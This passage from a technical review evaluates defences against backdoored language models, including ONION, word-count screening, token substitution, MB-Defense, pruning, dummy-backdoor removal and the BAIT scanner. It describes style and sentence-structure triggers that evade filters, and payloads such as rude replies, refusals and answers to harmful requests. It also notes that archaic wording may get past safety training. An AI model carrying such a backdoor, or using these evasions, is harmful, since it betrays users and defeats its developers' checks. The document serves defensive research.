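| Shakespeare | 6.5%, 2.0% | 0.5%, 1.0% |
| Informal | 11.0%, 7.0% | 2.5%, 1.5% |
| Legal | 0.0%, 0.5% | 0.5%, 0.5% |
| Step-by-step structure | 0.0%, 0.0% | 1.0%, 0.5% |

ONION flagged about four in five prompts containing a rare word but none in Biblical style, a slightly lower rate than for ordinary prompts. Of the styles, it flagged informal prompts most often, at 11%, perhaps because slang includes words to which a language model assigns low probability. On support tickets, though, it flagged informal prompts about as often as clean ones, so a flag there would give the company almost no information.

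LLaMA-3.1 also wrote the style-triggered prompts in these experiments, and a model tends to assign high probability to text it generated. This may explain why Mistral flagged more of the poetic, Shakespearean and informal instructions than LLaMA-3.1 did. It cannot explain why neither model flagged any Biblical-style instructions.

A cruder screen measures the perplexity of the whole prompt and rejects prompts that score high. Wei and colleagues found that Alpaca instructions in the step-by-step style had an average perplexity of 10.75, compared with 19.12 for the clean originals, so this screen would reject more clean prompts than triggered ones. They again measured perplexity with LLaMA-3.1, which probably widened the gap. They conclude that such filters would remove most prompts with an inserted word or sentence, but they compared only average perplexities and did not report how many prompts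 any given cut-off would catch.

The results for sentence structure are similar. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* tested ONION against five sentence templates, a rare-word trigger and a fixed sentence. These are the shares of triggered texts that it caught when the victim model was BERT:

| Dataset | Five sentence templates | Rare words | Fixed sentence |
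|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2.1% to 9.3% | 79.9% | 0% |
| AG's News | 3.1% to 25.1% | 95.3% | 0.5% |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia entries in 14 classes) | 1.8% to 18.4% | 99.7% | 0.2% |

Each test used equal numbers of triggered and clean texts, so the precision figures in the same results imply ONION's false alarm rate. On SST-2, ONION flagged about 7% to 9% of clean reviews. With the hardest template to detect, it caught only 2.1% of triggered reviews, so it flagged clean reviews about four times as often as triggered ones. With the easiest template, it caught 9.3%, which is barely above the false alarm rate.

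#### A table to treat with caution

Xu and colleagues tested ONION against reworded instructions. They report that it lowered the ASR of the plausible instruction by 0.35 to 3.52 points across their four datasets, from starting values between 88% and 99%. It lowered the ASR of the Biblical instruction by 0.20 to 8.98 points. These small effects fit the worked example, since deleting one word from a fluent instruction rarely improves it.

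Other figures in the same table conflict with the main results. ONION is reported to have lowered the ASR of the rare-word trigger on SST-2 by 7.09 points, but the main table gives that trigger an ASR of only 5.08%. Four other entries have the same problem, including a 6.75-point drop for a synonym trigger on TREC that had an ASR of 0.2%. The two tables may come from different runs or models, so it is worth checking the published version before using the exact figures.

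The comparison would be of limited use even if every figure were right, because the rare-word trigger hardly worked on SST-2 at a poisoning rate of 1% with correct labels. ONION therefore had almost no backdoor effect to remove. Wei and colleagues' detection rates are better evidence because they do not depend on how well the model learned the backdoor.

### Word counts did better on training data

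The claim that structure and style triggers defeat word screening rests mostly on ONION. Counting words in the training data worked much better against sentence structure in He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*. (This is a different team from the one that built BrieFool.)

They calculated a z-score for every word and discarded all training texts that contained a word with an extreme score. A second version also covered grammar by scoring the path from the top of a parse tree to each word's part of speech. They poisoned 20% of each dataset with the *Hidden Killer* template and wrong labels, screened it, and trained BERT on the remaining texts. Their datasets included QNLI and a version of SST-2 with 67,349 texts, about ten times as many as in the experiments described earlier.

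In the table, the figures in brackets are the shares of clean texts that each screen discarded by mistake.

| Dataset | Poisoned texts missed, words only | Poisoned texts missed, words and grammar | ASR, no screen | ASR, words and grammar | ASR, unpoisoned BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1.2% (26.5%) | 0.5% (26.5%) | 95.9% | 29.7% | 16.9% |
| OLID | 1.2% (1.1%) | 1.2% (24.1%) | 99.9% | 59.3% | 59.0% |
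| AG's News | 25.9% (12.1%) | 7.2% (32.1%) | 99.8% | 99.5% | 4.1% |
| QNLI | 0.5% (2.9%) | 0.5% (10.2%) | 99.1% | 19.1% | 3.9% |

On three of the four datasets, counting single words found about 99% of the texts with a trigger that supposedly has no fixed words. This is probably because the template tends to reuse the same words. A subordinate clause at the start of a sentence usually begins with a word such as "when", "if" or "because". The attacker gave thousands of such texts the same label, so these otherwise ordinary words became suspiciously correlated with it.

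The last column shows how often an unpoisoned BERT gave the target label to the restructured texts, a comparison that *Hidden Killer* lacked. On OLID the rate was 59%, so the screen had removed nearly all of the backdoor's effect even though ASR stayed at 59.3%. He et al. suspect that the rewriting damages the original text, which fits the earlier concern that a rewrite can lose the insult. On AG's News and QNLI the rate was only about 4%, so almost all of the ASR there came from the poisoning.

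A screen can detect most of the poisoned examples and still give no protection. On AG's News, the screen that included grammar removed almost 93% of the poisoned items, but about 1,560 of the 21,600 stayed in the training data, and the backdoor was as strong as before. Protection also depends on the victim model. After the same screening of QNLI, ASR was 60.3% with RoBERTa, about three times the rate with BERT.

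This also helps explain why ONION fails as a filter for training data even when the trigger is a rare word. When He and colleagues tried it, the rare-word backdoor still had an ASR of at least 99.8% on every dataset. Removing four in five poisoned examples from a dataset that is 20% poisoned leaves thousands behind, which is probably enough for the model to learn the backdoor, whereas blocking four in five triggered prompts stops four in five attacks.

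Discarding so many clean texts lowered BERT's clean accuracy by less than 0.2 points on average. Discarding a quarter of an instruction-tuning set might do more harm if that quarter contained the only examples of some tasks, but He and colleagues tested only classifiers.

Poisoning fewer texts did not always prevent detection by word counts. At a poisoning rate of 1%, word counts still identified 99.6% of the poisoned texts in QNLI and cut ASR from 87.1% to 4.4%. On SST-2, they missed 17.1% of the poisoned texts, and ASR fell from 75.6% to 38.2%. These attacks all used wrong labels. Correct labels would not hide the connection between a word and a label, but word counts become less informative when the attacker poisons only a few dozen texts.

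### The vocabulary that a style leaves behind

He and colleagues did not test style triggers, but Yan and colleagues did, in a setting where the attacker poisons 1% of the data and keeps the labels correct. Their main subject was BITE, an attack that spreads its signal over many ordinary words, such as "just", "really" and "film", so that each appears too often with the target label. Their defence, DeBITE, removes words strongly tied to a label from the training data. It lowered ASR for every attack they tested, including those using Biblical style and the *Hidden Killer* structure. They attribute its effect on these two attacks to the words that such rewriting introduces.

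This is direct but limited evidence that style triggers can leave countable traces in the text. The Biblical texts came from STRAP, whose rewrites were a weak trigger in similar tests by You and colleagues. DeBITE's success against them does not show that it would stop GPT-3.5's much more effective Biblical style.

GPT-3.5's denser style might be easier to find. A rough calculation, not an experiment, suggests what word counts could detect. Suppose an attacker adds 69 positive reviews in Biblical style to the 6,920 reviews in SST-2, and "thee" appears in 20 of them and nowhere else. Its z-score is about 4.3. An ordinary word such as "dull", found in 95 negative reviews and 5 positive ones, would score about 9.4 for the negative label. A program that discarded every text containing a word at least as skewed as "thee" would also discard much of the clean data.

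If the attacker poisoned 20% of the reviews in the same way, "thee" would score about 19 and stand out. Grouping related words would help at lower poisoning rates. If 60 of the 69 poisoned reviews contain at least one archaic word, and no clean review does, "contains an archaic word" scores about 7.4 as a single feature. A person reading the list of skewed words could also notice that "thee", "verily" and "unto" are strange words to find near the top for film reviews, whatever their exact scores.

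The same reasoning suggests that styles differ a great deal in how easily counts would expose them:

- Biblical and Shakespearean prose have many words that hardly anyone uses today. They should be the easiest to find, unless the training data includes scripture or old plays with many different answers.
- Slang is distinctive in a set of formal instructions but common in tweets and customer messages, where honest examples would hide the connection.
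- Legal prose and step-by-step explanations use mostly ordinary words, so a count of phrases such as "it is requested" might do better than a count of single words.
- A chatbot's paraphrase differs slightly from human writing in many word choices. Each word would have a weak connection to the label, and none might stand out.

A support desk could also screen prompts for archaic words. Blocking or inspecting every ticket that contains "betwixt" or "thee" would catch many Biblical-style triggers that ONION misses, with few false alarms. But the desk would first have to suspect an archaic style, and a similar list of slang words would flag many honest customers' tickets.

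Free-text answers pose another difficulty because they do not fall into a few classes. A developer could instead look for phrases that recur across answers. They could easily find an identical sentence at the end of many unrelated responses, like Wei and colleagues' website sentence, without knowing anything about the trigger. In Wei and colleagues' scenario, however, the attacker trains the model and never shows the victim the data, so the victim cannot search it.

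### Counting repeated instructions

A reworded instruction should be easier to find than a stylistic trigger, at least in the form Xu and colleagues tested. Every poisoned example in a dataset had the same instruction, so a developer who listed the distinct instructions in SST-2 would find two, the normal one with 6,851 examples and the attacker's with 69.

In a collection with several legitimate wordings for each task, an extra instruction would not look suspicious, but the answers paired with it would. All 69 examples with the attacker's instruction are positive, compared with about half of SST-2. If the instruction had been assigned to reviews at random, the probability that all 69 would be positive is less than 1 in 10¹⁹. The z-score also works here if the whole instruction is treated as a single word. It comes to about 8, which is close to the highest score that 69 examples can produce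 in SST-2, because all of them have the target label.

Xu and colleagues did not test such a count, so its usefulness is inferred from how they built the attack. A legitimate instruction can also have one-sided answers, for example when a contributor wrote it for only one kind of question, so a developer would need to read the flagged instructions before removing them. Still, reading a few dozen sentences is much less work than reading thousands of examples.

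Looking for archaic words would be less reliable than counting whole instructions. Xu and colleagues' Biblical instruction for film reviews contains "prithee" and "thine", but the one for hate speech has no archaic words. The plausible instructions, which worked best, also use ordinary vocabulary. Counting would detect all of these instructions equally well.

An attacker could avoid exact repetition by varying the wording, but might then need far more than a few dozen examples to teach the model the pattern.

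## Defences that do not search for a trigger word

A backdoored classifier labels a triggered review "Positive" because of the review's sentence structure or style, and would probably give the same label if the opinion in the review were reversed. A defender can look for this insensitivity to content without knowing the trigger. The possible defences depend mainly on whether the defender has the incoming prompts, the training data or only the finished model.

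### Changing the words and keeping the form

*Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* tests each incoming text by replacing its content words. The method leaves function words such as "when" and "the", punctuation marks and rare words alone, because a trigger is most likely to be there. The procedure has four steps:

1. The classifier labels the text, for example "Positive".
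2. A program replaces each remaining word with a common word of the same grammatical class that the classifier associates with a different label.
3. The classifier labels the altered text.
4. The program makes ten altered versions and flags the text if more than eight keep the original label with high confidence.

In an invented example, the clean review "A charming film with real warmth" might become "A dull mess with awful noise", and the label should change to "Negative". The triggered review "When the plot drags, the cast suffers" might become "When the joke stinks, the mess fails", but a backdoored model still outputs "Positive" because "when" and the comma are still there.

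The table shows the results for BERT. The false alarm rates in the third column follow from the study's precision and recall on equal numbers of triggered and clean texts.

| Dataset | Triggered texts caught, five sentence templates | Clean texts flagged in those tests | Triggered texts caught, style attack | ASR of the style attack without a defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 94.3% to 99.4% | 7% to 14% | 47.4% | 65.9% |
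| AG's News | 88.0% to 99.7% | 2% to 7% | 78.2% | 85.6% |
| DBpedia | 95.1% to 99.3% | 3% to 5% | 86.8% | 92.1% |

This defence detects sentence-structure triggers far better than ONION, which never caught more than about a quarter of the same triggers. The study does not report ASR after the defence, but the detection rates put an upper limit on it. On SST-2, the *Hidden Killer* template had an ASR of 97.3%, and the defence caught 96.4% of the triggered reviews. If a service blocked everything the defence flagged, ASR could not exceed 3.6%. The service would also block about 13% of its clean reviews, which would be a serious drawback for most businesses.

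The flagged texts can also reveal the trigger. The researchers parsed them and counted the templates. For each of the five templates the attacker used, that template was the most common in the flagged texts on all three datasets.

The style results are weaker. The researchers point out that the style attack itself often failed on SST-2, and a text that does not activate the backdoor would not be expected to keep its label after substitution. This explains only some of the misses, because with an ASR of 65.9% and a detection rate of 47.4%, at least 18 of every 100 triggered reviews would get the attacker's label without being flagged. Another likely cause is that some of the style is in the content words, so a substitution that keeps "thee" and "unto" may still remove some of it by replacing "mighty" and "rejoice".

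The same study tested the defence against BITE, which spreads its signal over many ordinary words. BITE had an ASR of 82.7% on SST-2, but the defence caught only 14% of its texts. A chatbot's paraphrase also spreads its signal over ordinary words, so token substitution would probably do badly against it too.

The method compares labels, so it does not apply directly to free text. A version for instruction triggers seems possible, although the study doesn't test one. A defender could run the same suspicious instruction on ten reviews whose correct labels are known. If the model labelled all ten "Positive", the instruction would be controlling the answer.

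### Rewriting the prompt

Another option is to paraphrase every prompt before the model reads it, in the hope of destroying the trigger. The token substitution study compared two ways of doing this. One forced every sentence into the same common structure, and the other translated each text into French and back. The study scores both as detectors, apparently by counting a text as caught when rewriting changes its label. These are the results for BERT and the *Hidden Killer* template:

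| Dataset | Common structure: triggered texts caught | Common structure: clean texts flagged | Round-trip translation: triggered texts caught | Round-trip translation: clean texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 50.9% | 19% | 2.8% | 10% |
| AG's News | 49.0% | 31% | 2.7% | 5% |
| DBpedia | 68.4% | 35% | 1.8% | 21% |

Translating the text into French and back had almost no effect, probably because French sentences can also open with a subordinate clause and a translator has no reason to move it. This agrees with earlier findings that learned paraphrases and requests for short answers mostly survive back-translation. Forcing the text into a new sentence structure caught half to two thirds of the triggers, but it also changed the label of up to a third of the clean texts.

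A current language model would do less damage than these older programs, and it should remove Biblical style fairly well if asked to rewrite a message in plain modern English. But if the trigger is a chatbot's own phrasing, a company that ran every customer's message through a similar chatbot might add the trigger to all of them.

Two other detectors, STRIP and RAP, alter a text slightly and measure how the classifier's confidence changes. In every test, each missed more than half of the texts with a syntactic trigger.

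### Correct examples in the prompt

Xu and colleagues tried a defence that does not change the suspicious text. They added two correctly answered examples of each label to a poisoned model's prompt, so that the model could copy the right behaviour. They tested this on the base and chat versions of LLaMA2 70B. Meta had already trained the chat version on human preferences (RLHF). The table gives the attack success rate (ASR).

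| Model | SST-2 | Hate speech | Tweet emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 96.5% | 83.3% | 84.4% |
| Base, with examples | 48.6% | 64.3% | 33.6% |
| Chat | 76.3% | 45.6% | 72.2% |
| Chat, with examples | 42.2% | 28.5% | 10.4% |

The examples lowered ASR in all six comparisons, by 17 to 62 points. But the base model still labelled almost half of the triggered negative SST-2 reviews "Positive", an error that a model of this size would rarely make without a backdoor. The comparison covers only ASR, so it does not show whether the examples affected ordinary accuracy. The examples also make every prompt longer, and they have to fit the task, which is easy for a service that only classifies reviews and much harder for a general chatbot.

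Meta's preference training came before the poisoning, so the chat version's lower figures suggest that it was harder to poison than the base version. They do not show that preference training removes an existing backdoor, and Kim and Lee cite earlier work in which it failed to do so. The chat version had also had ordinary instruction tuning, which may account for part of the difference. Safety training may also explain its low ASR on hate speech, since a payload that calls hateful posts harmless conflicts directly with that training.

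### Adding harmless backdoors to the training data

A developer who suspects that training data is poisoned but cannot find the poisoned examples can still change what the model learns from them. Kim and Lee do this by adding backdoors of their own, in a two-stage method called MB-Defense.

In the first stage, the developer picks four rare tokens, such as "mn" and "bb", and pairs each with a meaningless string of words. Examples of these pairings replace 4% of the training data, so the model learns the attacker's backdoor and the developer's four backdoors together. Kim and Lee expect the model to represent them similarly, as one general tendency to respond oddly when the input contains a trigger.

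The second stage trains the model to drop that habit, using 128 clean examples that a person can check by hand. Let x be an ordinary instruction with good answer y, let x_d be the same instruction with one of the developer's triggers, and let y_d be the meaningless answer. The loss is

L = −log p(y | x) − λ log σ(p(y | x_d) / p(y_d | x_d))

The first term keeps the model answering ordinary instructions properly. The second rewards it for preferring the good answer to the meaningless one when one of the developer's triggers is present, and λ sets the weight of that reward. The attacker's trigger does not appear in the formula, so the method works only if unlearning the developer's triggers also affects the attacker's.

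These are the results for the structure and paraphrase triggers, which earlier sections described without the defence:

| Trigger | Payload | Model | ASR, before → after | Clean accuracy, before → after | Clean accuracy, unpoisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Rude reply | Llama2-7B | 96.3% → 0.0% | 56.9% → 53.2% | 57.8% |
| Structure | Rude reply | Qwen3-8B | 87.6% → 0.0% | 83.5% → 78.0% | 90.4% |
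| Structure | Refusal | Llama2-7B | 87.2% → 1.8% | 48.6% → 53.2% | 57.8% |
| Structure | Refusal | Qwen3-8B | 88.5% → 1.8% | 87.6% → 88.9% | 90.4% |
| Paraphrase | Rude reply | Llama2-7B | 83.5% → 0.0% | 42.2% → 51.4% | 57.8% |
| Paraphrase | Rude reply | Qwen3-8B | 60.6% → 0.0% | 78.0% → 76.6% | 90.4% |
| Paraphrase | Refusal | Llama2-7B | 87.0% → 2.3% | 16.5% → 48.2% | 57.8% |
| Paraphrase | Refusal | Qwen3-8B | 35.8% → 0.5% | 58.3% → 76.6% | 90.4% |

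The drop in ASR is impressive, especially for the structure trigger, which resisted every other defence Kim and Lee tried. One of those defences replaced half of the poisoned model's weights with weights from a clean model, then trained the result on clean examples. It nearly eliminated the paraphrase trigger in three of four cases, but left the structure trigger with an ASR of 60% to 82%.

The defence reduces ordinary performance more than Kim and Lee suggest. They put the loss of clean accuracy at less than 7%, but measure it against the poisoned model. The defended model scored 12 to 14 points lower than an unpoisoned Qwen3-8B in three of the four cases.

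The defended model refused 1.8% of the restructured instructions, many of which made little sense, while an unpoisoned Llama2-7B refused 33%. Part of the improvement in refusals evidently came from making the model more willing to attempt damaged instructions, not from removing the backdoor. A model with a low ASR can still fail to follow these instructions correctly. On the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the defence reduced rude replies to restructured instructions to zero, and the model followed 68.7% of those instructions correctly.

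Kim and Lee checked whether the two sets of backdoors share a representation. Before the second stage, they measured how each trigger shifted Llama2-7B's final internal state. On average, the main directions of one set's shifts accounted for about 25% of the other set's shifts when the payload was rudeness, and 37% when it was refusal. Random directions accounted for about 0.1% or less. The overlap is well above chance but only partial, so it is surprising that it is enough to bring ASR so close to zero.

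The number of developer triggers made a large difference. The next table shows the results on Qwen3-1.7B when the payload was a rude reply.

| Developer's triggers | ASR, structure | ASR, paraphrase | Clean accuracy, structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.1% | 0.0% | 66.1% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 69.3% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 75.7% |
| 6 | 81.7% | 38.5% | 66.5% |

Kim and Lee think that six triggers taught the model to respond to anything unusual, which also strengthened the attacker's backdoor. This is a serious practical weakness because a developer who does not know the attacker's trigger cannot measure its ASR, and so cannot tell whether a setting worked. Clean accuracy gives only a rough hint. It was highest with four triggers, but two triggers removed the structure backdoor just as completely, with clean accuracy only about 3 points higher than in the two settings that failed.

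In all these tests, the attacker had poisoned 20% of the data, so the results do not show whether the defence would work as well against a few dozen poisoned instructions.

### Forgetting and pruning

Someone who downloads a finished model has to remove any backdoor without the data that created it. The bluntest method, SEAM, makes a poisoned model forget by training it on randomly labelled examples. Of the existing defences Xu and colleagues tried, only SEAM worked well against reworded instructions, but they consider it impractical because it greatly reduced accuracy on the normal task.

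Pruning is meant to be more selective. BERT's attention heads determine how much each word draws on the others, and some contribute little to ordinary tasks. If a backdoor relies on those heads, removing them should weaken the backdoor more than it reduces accuracy on the task. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* ranks the heads by importance on clean data, removes the least important ones until accuracy falls below a limit, and trains the remaining model on clean data. It tests six ways of choosing which heads to remove, all on SST-2. The table compares the best of them for each trigger with two forms of ordinary fine-tuning.

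| Repair | ASR, structure | Clean accuracy | ASR, style | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 41.7% | 91.9% | 35.4% | 92.3% |
| Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate | 33.4% | 91.5% | 28.2% | 91.3% |
| Pruning by gradient | 31.7% | 91.6% | 30.3% | 91.3% |
| Pruning by reinforcement learning | 35.5% | 92.7% | 28.1% | 92.8% |

The study concludes that gradient-based pruning is best against structural triggers and that reinforcement learning does better against style triggers, but the differences are too small to support much of a ranking. Fine-tuning with a higher learning rate came within 2 points of the best pruning method for structure and within 0.2 points for style, and the spread between repeated runs at that learning rate was almost 4 points.

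The comparison starts with a model already fine-tuned on clean data, so the table does not show how far ASR fell from its original level. The rewriting itself also causes some of the remaining ASR. He and colleagues found that an unpoisoned BERT gave the target label to 16.9% of restructured SST-2 reviews, about half of the 31.7% left after pruning. The amount of clean data needed may be a greater obstacle. The repair used 60,570 labelled reviews, and a user with that many could often train a classifier from a more trustworthy starting point.

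### Planting a second backdoor and removing it

Iwahana and colleagues use an idea close to Kim and Lee's, but their method also works on a finished model. The defender plants a dummy backdoor with a made-up trigger word and the same payload as the attacker's, then trains the model to behave properly when that word appears. If both backdoors produce the payload through the same internal mechanism, this training should also disable the attacker's backdoor.

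To see whether such a route exists, they measured how a trigger changes the model's internal activations. For a trigger t and layer ℓ, they averaged the change over a set of inputs:

Δ_ℓ(t) = average of [h_ℓ(g(x, t)) − h_ℓ(x)]

Here h_ℓ is the activation at that layer and g(x, t) is the input with the trigger. In the middle and later layers, the changes caused by two triggers of the same type, such as Biblical and Shakespearean style, had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. The similarity was still 0.6 to 0.8 between a made-up word and a style, or a made-up word and a sentence structure, so the models respond in similar ways even to triggers that look nothing alike.

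The main payload was answering harmful requests that the model would normally refuse. The structure is a question template. The table shows the results of repairing finished models, with helpfulness scored by GPT-4o from 0 to 10.

| Model | Trigger | ASR, before → after | Helpfulness, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Shakespeare | 92.9% → 7.1% | 5.21 → 5.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Structure | 77.8% → 2.0% | 5.04 → 5.19 |
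| Qwen2.5-7B | Shakespeare | 87.9% → 3.0% | 5.05 → 5.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Structure | 74.8% → 1.0% | 5.16 → 5.34 |
| Mistral-7B | Shakespeare | 86.9% → 1.0% | 4.58 → 4.04 |
| Mistral-7B | Structure | 54.6% → 0.0% | 4.60 → 4.16 |

Other repairs did much worse on Llama-3.1-8B. Training it to refuse ordinarily worded harmful requests lowered ASR to 24.2% for the structure trigger but only to 87.9% for the style trigger. Pruning the LoRA weights left the two rates at 70.7% and 91.9%. BEEAR, which searches for a change in the model's activations that imitates a backdoor and trains the model to resist it, lowered them to 16.2% and 58.6%.

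#### Was there a style backdoor to remove?

The high starting figures for style may not come from a backdoor. Iwahana and colleagues also tested a Biblical style and the *Hidden Killer* structure as dummy triggers in models that already had another backdoor, triggered by a random string. They measured how the models responded to each dummy trigger before and after planting it. The next table shows the share of harmful requests that the models did not refuse.

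| Model | Ordinary wording | *Hidden Killer* structure, before → after planting | Biblical style, before → after planting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1% | 30.3% → 81.8% | 85.9% → 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.1% | 24.2% → 69.7% | 76.8% → 82.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.0% | 25.3% → 74.8% | 78.8% → 81.8% |

Planting the structure backdoor made a large difference, but planting the Biblical one made almost none because the models already failed to refuse most Biblical requests. The small GPT-2 model that rewrote requests in Biblical style may have garbled them, or archaic wording may get around safety training. The measure also counts any answer without a typical refusal phrase as a success, even a useless one. The earlier random-string backdoor could also have made the models more responsive to odd input in general. Identifying the cause would require a test on unpoisoned models.

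The Shakespearean figures probably have the same problem. The repair still made the models refuse these requests, which is useful, but the fall from 92.9% to 7.1% is weak evidence that it removed a style backdoor.

A second payload gives much better evidence because the poisoned Mistral began its reply to a harmless request with a fixed insult, which rewriting alone would not produce. Repairing the finished model lowered ASR from 98.5% to 0.0% for Shakespearean style and from 96.0% to 3.0% for structure. Helpfulness also fell, from 4.54 to 3.92 for style and from 4.66 to 3.98 for structure. When the defender instead added the dummy backdoor during training, ASR fell just as far and helpfulness hardly changed for style.

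The defender has to know what the payload is. When the dummy backdoor produced the insult and the attacker's produced harmful answers, removing the dummy barely affected the attacker's backdoor. A company might reasonably guess that an attacker wants harmful answers, but it is much less likely to guess a particular advertisement or a bias about one politician. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummy backdoors with different payloads, which would take more resources and might reduce the model's general ability. They ran each experiment only once and did not test the defence against an attacker who knew about it.

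### Looking for the payload

BAIT, a scanner that Guangyu Shen and others presented in 2025, looks for the text that the attacker wants the model to produce, rather than searching for the trigger, so the trigger's form makes little difference.

BAIT relies on a side effect of poisoning. A model trained many times on the same payload learns its words as a sequence, so given the first word, it tends to predict the next with high probability even when the trigger is absent. BAIT tries possible first words after a set of ordinary prompts, extends each with the model's most likely next words across all the prompts, and looks for a sequence that stays unusually probable throughout. For example, a model poisoned with a fixed invitation to a website may follow "Visit" with the same address every time, whereas an ordinary model's next word should depend on the conversation.

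Wei and colleagues tested BAIT on models with their BadStyle backdoors, which make a model add a fixed sentence to a normal answer. BAIT identified 91.39% of the backdoored models, but only 31.94% when the attacker adapted the training to avoid detection. The attacker in their scenario controls the training, so the lower figure is the safer guide to what a company could expect against a determined attacker. An attacker who only contributes data has less room to adapt. Neither figure measures how often BAIT would wrongly flag a clean model.

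The method also needs a payload with fixed wording. The harmful answers in Pathmanathan and colleagues' attack share no sentence that it could find. In a classifier, the payload is a label that the model also routinely gives for legitimate reasons.

### Recovering a trigger from a finished model

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) provides about 800 backdoored models for auditors to practise on, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters, along with matched clean models. The auditor may inspect the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but does not have the training data, a trusted version of the same model, or any assurance that a backdoor exists.

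One of the triggers is the overall style of the prompt, with the poisoned prompts paraphrased in Gen-Z slang. The others include the word "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027", and various ways of referring to Joe Biden.

Hughes and colleagues report that the simplest search worked best. They took about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary, added the real trigger to the list, and inserted each candidate into about 150 test prompts. Ranking the candidates by attack success rate recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective. Methods that optimise a prompt step by step never found the trigger, only strings that made the model misbehave for other reasons.

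This result is weaker evidence about real audits than it may seem, because the researchers included the real trigger in the list of candidates and inserted it in the same position as in training. A search through the vocabulary could find a single token like "pls" without anyone suspecting it beforehand, but the vocabulary would not contain "the year is 2027" unless someone thought to add the phrase.

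A Gen-Z style cannot go on the list because it is not a string that a program can insert before or after a prompt, and a single slang word is at most a small part of it. The success of the token search is therefore no evidence that an auditor could recover the style trigger. The general finding that the backdoors have high ASRs also does not establish how well the Gen-Z trigger works.

The same limit applies to Khilar's work on reading a trigger from fine-tuned weights. Its example trigger is a fixed phrase, "Quartz ledger:". Recovering that phrase does not show that the weights would also yield a readable description of a style, which may not correspond to any single set of words.

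Hughes and colleagues also found that some poisoned models became easy to manipulate in general, or scored very differently on a truthfulness test. They treat these changes as a warning sign even when the search does not find the trigger. This could help detect style backdoors too, although a poorly trained model might show the same weakness without any attack.

An auditor could adapt the search by replacing the list of tokens with a list of styles. Testing 24,000 tokens on 150 prompts requires 3.6 million answers, while testing 40 styles on the same prompts would require 6,000. The list would have to include the trigger style or, if the backdoor over-generalises, one close to it. The audit would also need a comparison with clean models. In Iwahana and colleagues' experiments, rewriting requests in Biblical style made models without a Biblical backdoor stop refusing more than 70% of them,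 so an auditor who looked only at that number would wrongly report a backdoor.
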